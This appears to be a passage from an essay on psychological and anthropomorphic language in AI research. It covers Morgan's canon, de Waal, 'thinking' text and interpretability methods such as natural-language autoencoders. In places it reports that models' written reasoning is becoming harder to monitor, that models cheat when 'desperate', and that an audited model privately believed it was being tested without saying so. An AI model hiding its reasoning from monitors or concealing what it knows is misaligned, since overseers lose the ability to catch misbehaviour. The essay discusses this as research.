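If "he" and "she" together are twice as likely as "it", the score is log 2, which is above zero. An abstract counted as anthropomorphic if at least one of its sentences scored above zero.

| Abstracts | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Computational linguistics, 2007 to 2022 | 5% | 11% |
| Computer science, January 2023 to December 2024 | 34% | 40% |
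| Those that mention language models, same period | over 40% | 48% |

Rates were highest in work on interpretability, ethics and dialogue, and lowest in older subjects such as syntax.

The growth looks real, but the percentages are hard to interpret. The share can't have risen from 11% to 34% between 2022 and January 2023, so the two collections must differ in some other way. Longer abstracts are also more likely to contain at least one high-scoring sentence. Some of the most common verbs in high-scoring sentences were ones people routinely use for language models, so the measure partly tracks the topic. It also doesn't measure how often researchers call a model tired or bored.

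Ibrahim and Cheng are more interested in the assumptions behind the words. They examine five.

| Assumption | Evidence they offer | Does it show harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like methods are best for training | Models that read raw bytes avoid some problems of splitting text into word parts | No, only that an alternative is promising |
| Models should reason about human values to be safe | Training models to be warm made them less reliable and more sycophantic | Yes, from one kind of training |
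| Human tests measure what models can do | Models fail in ways that depend on how probable an example or task is, which human exams can miss | Yes, the exams gave an incomplete picture |
| Human-like behavior implies human-like intentions | Words such as "sycophancy" may lead to psychological remedies, such as prompts about independence | No, only argued |
| Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Structured prompts often work better than ordinary conversation | Yes, to users, but not to research |

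Even in the cases marked "yes" in the table, the harm comes from a method, and Ibrahim and Cheng don't show that the vocabulary led anyone to choose that method. Researchers may give models human exams because the exams already exist and are easy to score. Word parts are also a strange example for this argument, because the usual method picks them by how often strings of characters occur, which has little to do with how people read.

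They also credit thinking of models in human terms with some of the field's successes, including the discovery that models solve problems better when they work step by step. They want researchers to notice when they think this way and to try other approaches as well, without giving it up.

An experiment could test whether psychological terms affect what researchers try. Two groups would get the same results from a long agent task, but one would read that the agent "tires" and the other that its accuracy falls after step 100. Each group would then say what it would try next. If the first group proposes more pauses and encouragement, and fewer edits to the context, the wording has influenced their choices. The closest evidence we have is about users, who took "lazy" to mean unmotivated and offered to tip GPT-4 Turbo. When Aider built a prompt on that idea, the model's scores fell.

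### Text that looks like thinking

Many models write intermediate text before they answer, and companies and researchers call this text "thinking". Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2025 that this label is harmful. They said that people who accept it read the text as a record of how the model reached its answer, and then trust the answer because the text reads well.

Some of the experiments that Ibrahim and Cheng cite support this. In one, examples made of random tokens improved a model's performance as much as examples of worked reasoning did. In another, the model fed its internal state back into itself instead of writing words, so the intermediate steps needn't be in language. Shanahan similarly argues that we could fully trust a model's written argument only if we found a mechanism inside it that follows the logic.

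The label also matters for safety because developers read this text to catch misbehavior. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who assumes the text contains all of a model's thinking will therefore miss more than they would have a year ago.

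The text does help models, since those in Sinha and colleagues' tests could add up far longer lists when they wrote out their reasoning. "Scratch work" might be a better term, since notes in a margin can help someone reach an answer without recording everything that went into it. The evidence shows that reading the text as a full record is a mistake, but the claim that the word "thinking" causes this mistake is, again, only an argument.

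### Two opposite errors in animal psychology

Psychologists who study animals have had this argument for more than a century. In 1894 C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that an animal's behavior should not be explained by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan had watched his dog Tony learn to open a gate. Tony used to push his head between the railings, happened to lift the latch, and gradually got quicker at it. A visitor who saw only the result might have concluded that the dog understood latches.

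Sinha and colleagues did something similar when they edited the model's history and found that imitation could explain late mistakes that look like fatigue.

The canon is harder to apply when we can't tell which explanation is lower. Habit is clearly a simpler explanation than understanding for a dog's behavior, but it isn't obvious that copying a pattern is simpler than continuing a character for a model that learned from millions of stories. Morgan later added that the canon permits the richer explanation if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty. The emotion vectors are evidence of roughly this kind for "desperate", because researchers can measure them separately from the cheating they are supposed to explain. Nobody has made such a measurement for "tired" during a long task.

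The primatologist Frans de Waal warned against the opposite error, "anthropodenial", which is rejecting similarities between humans and other animals before looking at the evidence. A scientist might insist, for example, that a tickled chimpanzee produces "vocalized panting" rather than laughter. De Waal thought this only seemed cautious. When two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that the causes are alike too, since otherwise evolution must have produced the same behavior twice in different ways.

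A language model isn't related to us, so this argument doesn't transfer directly. But a model gets much of its behavior from human writing, which could play a similar role. If so, we should expect similarities in what people describe in writing and training rewards, such as what frightened people say and what desperate people do, but not in anything that depends on a body. For example, if people tire because by-products build up in the brain, a model wouldn't acquire that process from text.

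De Waal's argument therefore gives us a reason to look for desperation in a model, and even for a character who sounds tired after a long day, but not to expect that pausing overnight would help.

### Could mechanism replace psychology?

If researchers could explain everything a model does by its internal workings, psychological terms might seem unnecessary. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to do this by breaking models down into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact, but a complete account has proved difficult. Lindsey writes that the team has now moved toward work that can help safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that do this, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

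Google DeepMind's team had already given up on complete understanding a year earlier and turned to problems where researchers can check their progress on current models (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

Cammarata has become more optimistic about interpreting neurons, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of a model's neurons. Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B count a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of the cases examined have one main job and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained, but calls this a working hypothesis. The percentages also depend on what counts as one job.

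Two studies from November 2026 support the same conclusion. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions fit them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron adds to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1, for example, adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

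That last result suggests why understanding individual neurons wouldn't settle whether psychological terms are useful. Someone who knew what every neuron in Sonnet 4.5 does would still have to work out which of them act together to make the model rush at the end of a task, and would then want a short name for what they found. Haiku 4.5 also receives a running token count but has different neurons, so a list of Sonnet's neurons wouldn't tell us whether Haiku rushes too. The description "it acts on a low estimate of how many tokens it has left" could be true of both models.

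Most of the alternatives to psychological terms in earlier sections also describe models at a higher level than neurons. Self-conditioning, for example, is a claim about behavior that researchers tested without examining a model's internals. Some higher-level description therefore seems unavoidable, but it doesn't have to be psychological. Describing a model as "out of options" may work as well as calling it "desperate".

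Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text bring psychological language back. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe a piece of the model's internal activity in words. The other learns to reconstruct the activity from the description alone, and training rewards both when the reconstruction is close. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude, in the researchers' words, "believed, but did not say" that it was in a test.

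McDermott's warning applies here too, because the describing model learned from human writing and may use human terms regardless of what the activity represents. Its training doesn't directly reward accurate or even understandable descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

The same tool could help test the words users apply to long sessions. Researchers could record a model's activity late in a task and give the reconstructing copy two descriptions of similar length, one saying the assistant is worn out and the other saying the context is long and contains many errors. If the first gave a clearly better reconstruction, that would be some evidence for the tired character. Researchers would need to repeat the test with paraphrases, because the two copies are trained together and may use some words in ways that differ from their ordinary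 meaning.
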